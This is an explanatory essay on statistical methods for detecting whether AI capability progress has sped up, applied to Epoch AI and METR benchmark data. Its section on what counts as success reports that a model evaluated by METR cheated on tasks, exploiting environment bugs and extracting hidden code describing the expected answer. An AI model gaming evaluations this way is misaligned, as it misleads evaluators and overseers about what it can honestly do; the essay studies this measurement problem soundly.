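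With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off about three periods after the bend. A threshold of 2 would set it off at time 6, but a single lucky gain of 5 would then trigger it at any time. Engineers describe this trade-off using the average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while the pace is steady and short once the pace has changed.

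CUSUM detects small, lasting shifts well. SAS's *XCHART Statement* cites a finding that one version detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a chart that tests each observation separately. But the user has to know the normal gain and its usual scatter, and for AI models these have to be estimated from a few earlier releases rather than the thousands of parts a factory can measure. Releases are also unevenly spaced, so two records set a week apart can imply an enormous yearly pace.

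Bayesian online change-point detection gives a probability instead of an alarm. In the version that Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, set out, the program keeps a list of possible answers to the question of how many observations have passed since the last change. Each answer has a probability. When a new observation arrives, the program works through these steps:

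1. For each possible answer, calculate how likely the new observation was, given only the data since that supposed change.
2. Multiply the answer's probability by that likelihood.
3. Divide the result between "the run goes on" and "a new run starts now", using a stated chance of change per observation.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the pace changes on average once in ten releases, and the next result is ten times as likely under a new pace as under the old one. That result raises the probability that the pace has changed from 10% to 53%. A second result like it raises the probability to 92%, ignoring the chance of another change. If the pace changes on average once in a hundred releases instead, the same two results raise the probability from 1% to 9% and then to 50%.

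The starting assumption about how often the pace changes matters a great deal when there are only two surprising results, and AI history contains too few known changes of pace to estimate that frequency. Adams and MacKay tried the method on much longer records: 4,050 measurements from a drilled well, three years of daily share returns and 111 years of coal-mining disasters. With that much data, the evidence can outweigh a poor starting assumption.

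### Choosing the curve that predicts best

Analysts can also fit several curves to only the earlier data and see which best predicts the later data. This approach doesn't require a null model or critical values. Extra coefficients improve a curve's predictions only if they capture a pattern that continues into the later data.

The first seven points of the invented series already show a slight bend. When fitted to those points, a single line predicts the last three with a root-mean-square error of 4.5. A quadratic, which lets the pace rise steadily, has an error of 0.8. Two lines split after the fifth point have an error of 2.8, because the second line is fitted to only two points and is much too steep. At this stage the two lines predict less accurately than the quadratic, although they fit the complete series best.

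Predictive tests therefore favour descriptions that can be fitted to little data. They measure how well a description forecasts, which is slightly different from testing whether the pace changed on a particular date.

Epoch AI used this approach in its April 2026 study of acceleration, which found it on three of four measures. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2. Each was a candidate for these eight curves, with t for time in years and y for capability:

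| Curve | Formula | How the pace behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one breakpoint | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
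| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The piecewise curve has one line or two, whichever gives the better BIC. The log-augmented and quadratic curves can't bend downwards, so the design is much better at detecting a speed-up than a slowdown. If the logarithm of the time horizon grows exponentially, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

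Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of data points can affect the apparent pace. The first, which is usual in earlier work, keeps only models that set a record at release. The second takes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two have a value for every day. One carries the current record forward until a model beats it, and the other draws a straight line from each record to the next. The straight lines prevent a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress.

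Epoch AI validated the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured the errors on later data, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. The first cutoffs were January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Each curve's first fit used at least four or five points.

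Epoch AI calculated the errors for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon in advance, which removes one chance to pick a flattering result. For the two versions of the data that list individual releases, it averaged the errors once over releases and once over days, so each measure has six rankings of the eight curves.

The last step checks whether a ranking depends on one or two models. Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the days in the daily versions, and ranked the curves again. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With twenty releases or fewer, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

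The design is careful, and the results agree across four versions of the data, so a quirk of preparation is unlikely to have caused them. But all four versions use the same few models. Turning fifteen releases into a thousand daily values adds no information about the pace, and a single strong release is in the hidden data at successive cutoffs. Six rankings that agree are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent studies would be.

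The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI included it after reasoning models had already done well, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to separate them from other models. Testing predictions on held-out data protects against overfitting the coefficients, but it can't fully protect against using hindsight to choose which curves to test.

### A sharp break or a smooth curve

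If the pace rises gradually, a single line fits badly and a Chow test will probably find a break somewhere. A significant break is therefore not evidence that the change was sudden. To find out, the analyst has to compare the broken line with smooth curves. For the invented series, the best fits are:

| Curve | Coefficients | Squared error | BIC | Prediction for time 10 | Prediction for time 12 |
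|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 27.3 | 33.1 |
| Two lines that meet | 4 | 2.0 | −6.9 | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 3.2 | −4.6 | 31.4 | 42.2 |
| Exponential | 3 | 3.7 | −3.0 | 32.0 | 44.8 |
| Hyperbolic | 3 | 4.2 | −1.9 | 32.2 | 46.5 |

All four accelerating curves fit much better than the single line, and the differences in fit among the four are much smaller. Within the range of the data, the quadratic stays within 0.7 of the two lines, and the noise is about 0.6. The BIC is slightly better for the two lines, but that could change if a couple of results were slightly different.

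The curves separate only later, so data that barely distinguish them are compatible with very different futures. At time 10 the two lines and the quadratic differ by 1.0, and a single noisy result may not be enough to tell them apart. At time 12 they differ by almost 4. The hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at time 22, while the two lines keep rising by 4 per period forever.

Epoch AI had the same problem. On each measure that showed acceleration, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best one, so the study couldn't determine a growth rate. "Progress sped up" is a much safer conclusion from such data than "progress doubled in pace in a particular month" or "progress is growing exponentially".

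Productivity researchers have had a similar difficulty for longer. Van Norden reports that tests for sharp breaks found surprisingly little evidence of them in the productivity data of several economies, and that one economist considered this consistent with a trend that drifts gradually. The estimates from that economist's gradual model were also very uncertain. For the United States, the 90% interval for current trend growth was 1.6 percentage points wide.

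### How soon a test can notice

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. A rough calculation shows how power grows over time. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, the pace doubles, a new record arrives every two months, and each record has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly.

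If the analyst can rule out a jump in level, a test at the 5% significance level has a 13% chance of detecting the doubling in pace after two months, 46% after four and 88% after six. If the pace rises by only half, reaching a chance of about 88% takes ten months. If the analyst has to allow for a jump, the chance of detecting the doubling after six months falls to 22%, and it doesn't pass 90% until after a year. Having to estimate the old trend and the date of the change would delay detection further.

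Ho and colleagues report faster detection in a simulation. They generated artificial models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster and gave them scores on artificial benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one breakpoint, mainly to the frontier models, without specifying where the breakpoint was. They counted an acceleration as detected once the ratio of the two slopes passed a set threshold.

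With moderate noise, and with every model following the faster trend, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was somewhat slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold rise was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold or an eightfold one.

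The program also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the program reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and length of observation. A conventional test is usually designed to have a false alarm rate of 5%. The high rate probably helps explain the short delay, since a program that often reports an acceleration when there is none will also tend to report one soon after a real change.

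Suppose one monitoring period in ten contains a real doubling and the program catches every one. If it also raises false alarms in 38% of the other periods, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence, and they call it "fairly *ad hoc*". Epoch AI's summary for general readers includes the figure of two to three months but omits the false-alarm rate.

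The artificial world in the paper's appendix example has 30 benchmarks and 600 models, released evenly over ten years. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the program discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The evenly spread releases and random choice of tests make the task easier than in reality, where developers release models in clusters and often test new models mainly on new benchmarks.

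The example noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units, about five weeks of progress at the real frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. The artificial frontier may rise more slowly, because the appendix refers to the rate of 0.55 but its example figures (a gain of 3.5 units in ten years) imply 0.35. If a pace of 0.35 units a year doubles, capability is about 0.09 units above the old trend after three months, which is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise in a single model.

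Some details of the set-up are unclear. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, while the appendix lists 2.5 and 5. The share of models that accelerate in the narrow scenario is 25% in one place and 10% in the other. The printed formula adds noise to capability before the break but not after it. This may be a notation error, but if the program also left out the noise, the new pace would have been unrealistically easy to detect.

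The most favourable assumptions are that the artificial pace changes only once, suddenly, and without a jump in level. The noise is independent and normally distributed, although three of the four tests that Ho and colleagues ran on the real data rejected a normal distribution. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods. A gradual rise from 10 points a year to 20 would look almost exactly like the old trend in its first months.

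If the detection rule's threshold is a ratio of 2, it will miss an exact doubling of the pace about half the time, even with years of data, because estimation error will put the estimated ratio below 2. On the real capability data, the program estimated a ratio of 1.95, which didn't count as a detection. A rule based on whether the interval for the ratio excludes 1 would avoid this problem.

Economists have had to wait much longer to detect changes in productivity growth. Van Norden's simulations suggest that his test would detect a lasting change of 1.4 percentage points in yearly growth within two years slightly more than half the time. For a change half that size, the test would need five years to have an even chance of detecting it. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but research he cites found that forecasters hardly changed their long-run estimates until 1999,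 then raised them sharply in 2000.

AI capability should be easier to track, because a doubling is a large change and new models appear often. Even so, two to three months is probably only long enough for a first, unreliable warning. On the rough figures above, it takes closer to a year to be confident that the slope has changed and that a strong release wasn't just a one-time jump.

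## Ruling out noise and measurement changes

The tests in the previous section mostly treat noise as scatter around a fixed line, so a score that comes out two points too high has no effect on the next one. That describes measurement error well, but progress itself is uneven, and developers keep what they gain. If a company finds a better training method a year earlier than expected, its later models benefit as well. A null model for AI progress should therefore allow the effects of chance to carry over from one model to the next.

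### A random walk with drift

The simplest model of this kind is a random walk with drift. In each period the index rises by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the next period starts from wherever the index has ended up:

index this quarter = index last quarter + drift + shock

Suppose the drift is 3.5 points a quarter and the shocks are independent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Over a year the drift adds 14 points, and the four shocks together have a standard deviation of 2.5 × √4, or 5 points. About one year in six will therefore show progress of 19 points or more, even though the drift hasn't changed.

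Comparing two adjacent years is noisier still, because the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. In 22% of such pairs, the second year is at least 1.5 times as fast as the first, and in about 10% it is at least twice as fast.

The evidence for a speed-up in the ten-point series from the previous section is much weaker under this null model. The first five gains average 2.0 and the last four average 4.0. If the points scatter around fixed lines, a constant pace would produce a result this strong in fewer than one in a thousand series. If they follow a random walk, a t-test on the gains puts the chance at about 1.5%, even if the analyst chose the date in advance. The crude correction for searching five dates lowers the threshold to 1%, so the series would fail the test.

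The model also shows how far a forecast can miss when the pace hasn't changed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the shocks, m the number of past changes used to estimate the drift, and τ the number of steps ahead.

1. The estimated drift is the average of m past changes, so its error has a variance of σ²/m.
2. A forecast τ steps ahead multiplies that error by τ, which contributes a variance of τ²σ²/m.
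3. In the meantime τ new shocks arrive, with a total variance of τσ².
4. The past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up.

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With eight quarters of past data and the same shocks as before, the formula gives these results:

| Quarters ahead | Standard deviation of the forecast error | Extra points if the pace doubles | Extra points divided by the standard deviation |
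|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 28 | 2.8 |

If the pace rises by only half, the figures in the last column are half as large. They never quite reach 2, however long the analyst waits, because two years of past data are too few to estimate the old pace precisely enough. The only remedy is a longer baseline period, provided the pace was constant throughout it.

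In practice, σ is also unknown. Estimating it from the same m changes multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated σ², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.4 for eight changes and 2 for five.

### How well the model described other technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this null model on the costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and household appliances. They used the logarithm of cost, so a constant drift means a constant percentage fall each year. For each technology, they picked a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

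The squared errors grew with the forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The shocks weren't independent, and an unusually good year tended to be followed by another. The model fitted well when 0.63 of each year's shock carried over into the next. Farmer and Lafond chose that figure to match the errors, but direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25.

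Correlated shocks make it easier to mistake luck for a burst. If the same carry-over applied to the quarterly shocks in the invented index, the standard deviation of yearly progress would rise from 5 points to 6.5, and the chance of a year with 19 points or more would rise from 16% to 22%.

Farmer and Lafond also found that costs fell less predictably for technologies that improved faster. For transistors, the yearly noise was about half the size of the yearly drift, and for DNA sequencing the two were about equal. In the invented index, the noise is a little over a third of the drift, so real AI progress could easily be less steady than the example.

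The exact figures may not carry over from technology costs to AI scores. Some of the 53 technologies also changed pace, and Farmer and Lafond's error estimates include those changes. A null model with that much noise therefore makes it slightly too easy to dismiss a real change as noise.

### Searching until something looks fast

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test. In 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Under the correction used for break dates, each of the 20 tests would have to pass at the 0.25% level. The number of tests should include every benchmark, company, scale and success rate that someone tried, even those that showed nothing and were never published.

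Measures of AI progress are rarely independent, since they mostly cover the same models. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but any false alarms tend to come in groups. If one model happens to be unusually good for its date, several benchmarks will rise above their trends together.

Different methods can also make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time (Moore's law) with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Finding a burst with two methods in the same data is therefore much weaker evidence than finding it in two separate datasets.

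Choosing dates is another kind of search. In the random walk above, there is a 40% chance that at least one of three calendar years reaches 19 points. The chance is higher if the analyst can start the year in any quarter.

The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons can depend heavily on the start date. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so could a start date just before a run of strong models. METR gave confidence intervals for the first two figures but not the third. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original hint of faster growth in 2024 was based on only six data points.

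A simple check is to move the burst's start and end dates by one or two releases and leave out the strongest model. If the burst disappears, the evidence for it came mostly from one or two results.

### More releases and lucky records

Suppose the best model inside AI companies improves by 14 points a year, and they release a new one once a year. On average, the best public model is then six months, or 7 points, behind. If they switch to a release every two months, the average gap shrinks to about 1 point. The public frontier gains almost 6 extra points during the switch, although research is no faster. This level jump disappears if the analyst compares scores only at release dates or draws a straight line from each record to the next.

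Frequent releases can also raise the record score by chance. If two equally capable models have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score is on average 1.1 points above their true ability. With eight such models, the highest score is on average 2.8 points above it. Going from two models to eight therefore raises the expected record by 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year, even though no model is more capable.

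A lucky record also stays on the chart until another model beats it. If a model scores 4 points above its true ability, the frontier takes more than three months to catch up. The chart then shows a false burst followed by a false slowdown. Testing the record holder again on new tasks would help, because luck doesn't usually repeat. Fitting a trend through all major releases, including those that set no record, would also help.

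Claude Opus 4.6 set a record that was uncertain in this way. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress even at the fast rate of one doubling every 89 days. Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

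### OpenAI's estimate of training compute

The choice of data can affect estimates of how fast AI inputs are growing. In a well-known example, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. At the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

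The trend came from 15 systems. According to the caption that AI Impacts reproduces, OpenAI chose relatively well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time and for which enough detail was published to estimate that computation. Selecting partly for heavy use of computation works well for tracking the frontier, but it makes the trend depend on a few extreme cases.

The last data point, AlphaGo Zero, had a particularly large effect on the estimated doubling time. A 300,000-fold rise in computation is about 18 doublings. If AlphaGo Zero had used ten times the computation expected from the trend at the time, removing that excess would leave about 15 doublings. The doubling time calculated from the two endpoints alone would then be 4.2 months instead of 3.4.

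Within weeks of the 2018 estimate that AI compute was doubling every 3.4 months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would quickly become unaffordable. Later data for 2012 to 2022 gave a doubling time of 5.7 months. That is about 21 doublings in ten years, compared with 35 at the 2018 rate, so extrapolating the 2018 figure over the whole decade would have overestimated the growth in compute by a factor of nearly 20,000.

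If both estimates were right for their periods, only about three doublings would be left for the years after AlphaGo Zero. One explanation is that AlphaGo Zero was far ahead of its time and other projects needed years to catch up. The two datasets also include different systems, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference was a real slowdown. Growth was extremely fast by either estimate, but the 2018 rate did not last.

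### When the test itself changes

METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also revised 53 tasks, switched the software it uses to run the tests, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

The new suite made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

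GPT-4's time horizon may also have been revised so much because it was only a few minutes on both suites. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A slight difference in a model's measured ability can therefore shift its time horizon a lot in this range.

An analyst who mixes results from the two versions can create a false burst. On the old suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5, released a few months later, had one of 138 minutes, which is a gain of 0.6 doublings. On the new suite, the figures are 121 and 214 minutes, a gain of 0.8 doublings. But comparing o3's old-suite figure with GPT-5's new-suite figure gives a gain of 1.2 doublings, about twice the gain on the old suite.

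The new suite is probably the better measure, because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. But most of the tasks and models are the same as before, so its results aren't independent confirmation of a faster pace.

The change of software seems to have mattered less. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and two of the models did significantly better with the old system. When METR compared the systems task by task, only three tasks differed significantly. Chance could easily produce that many in roughly 170 comparisons at the 5% level.

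In March, METR (2026) reported that it had just corrected a mistake in its statistical program. The program penalised steep success curves, so the fitted curves were too shallow. This pushed the 50% horizons of strong models up and tended to push those of weak models down, which made the trend too steep. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at one doubling every 89 days. The difference is small in a two-year trend but large when comparing two models released two months apart.

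### The longest tasks

The strongest models can do nearly all the shorter tasks, so their horizons depend on a few long ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where most of 2025's measured progress took place. Succeeding at one more task raises the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points.

When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work, accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much influence a few tasks have on the estimate.

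The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks at the top of the list are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, just as record scores are often lucky. A rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. The second figure is 1.2 doublings below 12 hours, or about three and a half months of progress at the 89-day rate.

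These corrections are very uncertain, and METR warns against relying on the exact numbers. But most of the reasonable alternatives it tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and several hardly affect older ones. A bias that grows towards the end of a record is especially troublesome because it looks like acceleration.

### What counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

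| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the usual rule, there was no improvement on the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 from February. If cheating is counted as success, the horizon doubled at least 4.5 times in under five months, compared with about 1.5 times if it had kept doubling every 89 days. The same test runs could therefore support a claim of stagnation or a very large burst.

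METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. That is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but because the judgement relies on the trend, it can't also be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

The usual rule, which counts every cheating attempt as a failure, can also bias the results. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so if newer models cheat more often, the rule will hide some of their progress. Fixing the bugs and running the tasks again would be better than any of the three rules.

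By November, METR was emphasising both rapid progress and the difficulty of measuring it, as in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

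The new tasks should make it easier to measure strong models, but they also change the measurement again, so later results will need a baseline from older models on the same tasks. Secondary reports can also introduce errors. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, but METR's original estimate was about seven. If the current doubling time were four months, the slope ratio would be 1 with the four-month baseline and 1.75 with the seven-month baseline.

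### How a real burst can stay hidden

Strict checks reduce false alarms but also make real bursts easier to miss. In the invented index, with eight quarters of past data, a test at the 5% level has a 74% chance of detecting a doubling of the pace that lasts a year. If the pace rises by only 50%, the chance is 31%. These figures assume that the analyst knows σ and when the change began, so the real chances are lower.

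Correcting for 20 tests reduces the chance of detecting the doubling from 74% to 30%. Choosing one or two main measures before looking at the results is therefore better than testing everything and applying a severe correction afterwards.

A test that is too easy can hide a burst. None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the frontier moved quickly from 20 hours to 80, the suite could show little more than that the new models were above 16 hours. METR also had not published horizons for some notable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so even a clear advance might be missing from the chart.

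A result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence of a constant pace unless the test had a good chance of finding a change. The range of possible slope ratios is more informative. A range of 0.9 to 1.2 would rule out a large burst, while a range of 0.7 to 2.5 would leave the question open.

### A checklist for a claimed burst

1. Simulate a constant pace with lasting shocks, and count how often it produces a slope ratio as large as the observed one.
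2. List every series, scale and breakpoint that anyone tried, and adjust the significance level for the search.
3. Move the start and end dates by one or two releases, then leave out the strongest model.
4. Repeat the analysis with all major releases as well as with records, and check whether releases became more frequent.
5. Take old and new scores from the same edition of the test, with the same tasks, software and scoring rules.
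6. Count the tasks that separate the newest models, and find out how many of them have measured human times.
7. Recalculate the result with each reasonable treatment of cheating and faulty tasks.
8. Work out how large a burst the data could have missed.

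## The speed-up of 2024 in public capability data

The best-documented change of pace in AI capability happened in 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. Applying the same method to METR's time horizons, it estimated a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

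The standard ECI leaves out models from before 2023, which would have made the baseline period very short. Epoch AI therefore extended the data back to December 2021 by including older models with as few as three benchmark scores. That gave 149 models, but only 17 records. Epoch AI then fitted two connected lines, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend between them, and kept the date with the smallest squared error.

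The broken line has the better BIC, at 47.0 against 50.4 for a single line. If a break and a constant pace seemed equally likely beforehand, this difference makes a break between five and six times as likely as a constant pace. That is fairly good evidence, but well short of the difference of 10 usually considered very strong. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records at random 2,000 times, the broken line had the better BIC in about 80% of cases.

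The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

One of the records probably has the wrong date. Epoch AI's table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points in May 2024, but a later edition lists two versions of the model, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7. Without the May record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken the lead in June with 130.0 points. Refitting the lines with that change and the same breakpoint raises the slope ratio slightly, to 2.0.

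### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI's April 2026 study found acceleration on three of its four measures, including a mathematics index that ranges from school competitions to FrontierMath's research-level questions. On these three, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but its record from before reasoning models was too short to rule one out.

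In an update with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's ECI trend line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6.4 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The line for reasoning models starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and rises by about 14.2 points a year. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, which is nearly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. The 2024 change therefore looks like both a jump in level and a steeper slope.

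The jump may also explain why the first analysis put the break in April, five months before the first reasoning models. That analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so the steeper line had to start early to reach the higher level. Extended backwards, the line for reasoning models crosses the line for non-reasoning models in early February 2024. A fit without a jump could therefore have put the break in the spring even if the pace did not change until September.

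### How much the baseline matters

Epoch AI says that excluding models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. This seems right about whether there was a speed-up, but the slope ratio changes a great deal. The first three rows of this table use the 17 records from Epoch AI's first analysis, with the breakpoint fixed at 8 April 2024 and only the start of the baseline changed.

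| Baseline | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line from December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Fitted line from GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| Fitted line from GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), endpoints only | 3.3 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Non-reasoning line, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

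The pace after the break is nearly the same in every row, so almost all of the differences come from the baseline. In the fourth row, the score rose from 125.8 points for GPT-4 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain of 4.2 points in 1.27 years.

The starting date has such a large effect because the frontier rose unevenly in the early records. It rose from 104.0 to 118.6 points in just over three months, between December 2021 and March 2022. It gained another 7 points in the year to GPT-4, then less than 1 point in almost a year. The average of 8.3 points a year covers both a steep climb and a plateau, and the frontier never rose at that rate for long.

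*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls GPT-4's time at the top of the index a record run. A baseline that begins with GPT-4 will look slow whether the model was ahead of its time or scored high by chance. The 90% interval for its score is very wide, from 114.6 to 132.7 points, and a version that OpenAI released three months later scored 121.9. If the first version's true score was 122, the pace from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 6.3 points a year rather than 3.3, and the slope ratio is about 2.5 rather than 4.7.

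Starting earlier includes the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which any fair account of the old pace should probably include. But it also adds the least reliable scores. The interval for Gopher, the first model in the series, is 27 points wide. I would not rely heavily on any single row, but a ratio between 2 and 4 seems easier to defend than 6.

The strength of the evidence for a speed-up, when tested against a null model with lasting shocks, also depends on the baseline. In the updated data, the frontier's quarterly gains from December 2024 to June 2026 have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If earlier gains varied as much, the change measured from December 2021 is about 1.7 standard deviations. A change at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, even if the break date had been chosen in advance. Measured from GPT-4, the change is more than three standard deviations.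 These figures are rough because six quarterly gains are too few to estimate the noise reliably.

### METR's doubling times

METR's figures also depend on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the old and new task suites:

| Models included | Old suite | New suite | Yearly growth on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
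| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The pace since 2024 is 2.2 times the pace since 2019 on the new suite and 1.8 times on the old one. But the average since 2019 includes the fast years, so if growth really sped up in 2024, the ratios in the table understate how much faster it has been since then than before.

METR's older results show the trend before the plateau that followed GPT-4. In the old-suite figures that Epoch AI reproduces, the time horizon rose from 0.15 minutes for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling every 198 days on average. The slope ratio of about 2 therefore doesn't depend on the plateau, but it does depend on a few weak models and on tasks that take people seconds.

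The table can't show when the pace changed, because METR chose round calendar years and didn't test for a breakpoint. For the period since 2023, the 95% interval on the old suite is 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196 days, while the interval on the new suite is 107 to 161 days, entirely below it.

The 2019 row for the new suite also mixes results from two suites, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old results instead. The first GPT-4's time horizon was 35% shorter on the new suite than on the old one, a drop of 0.6 of a doubling. If the older models' time horizons would have dropped by a similar amount, the combined series understates growth before GPT-4 and overstates the later acceleration.

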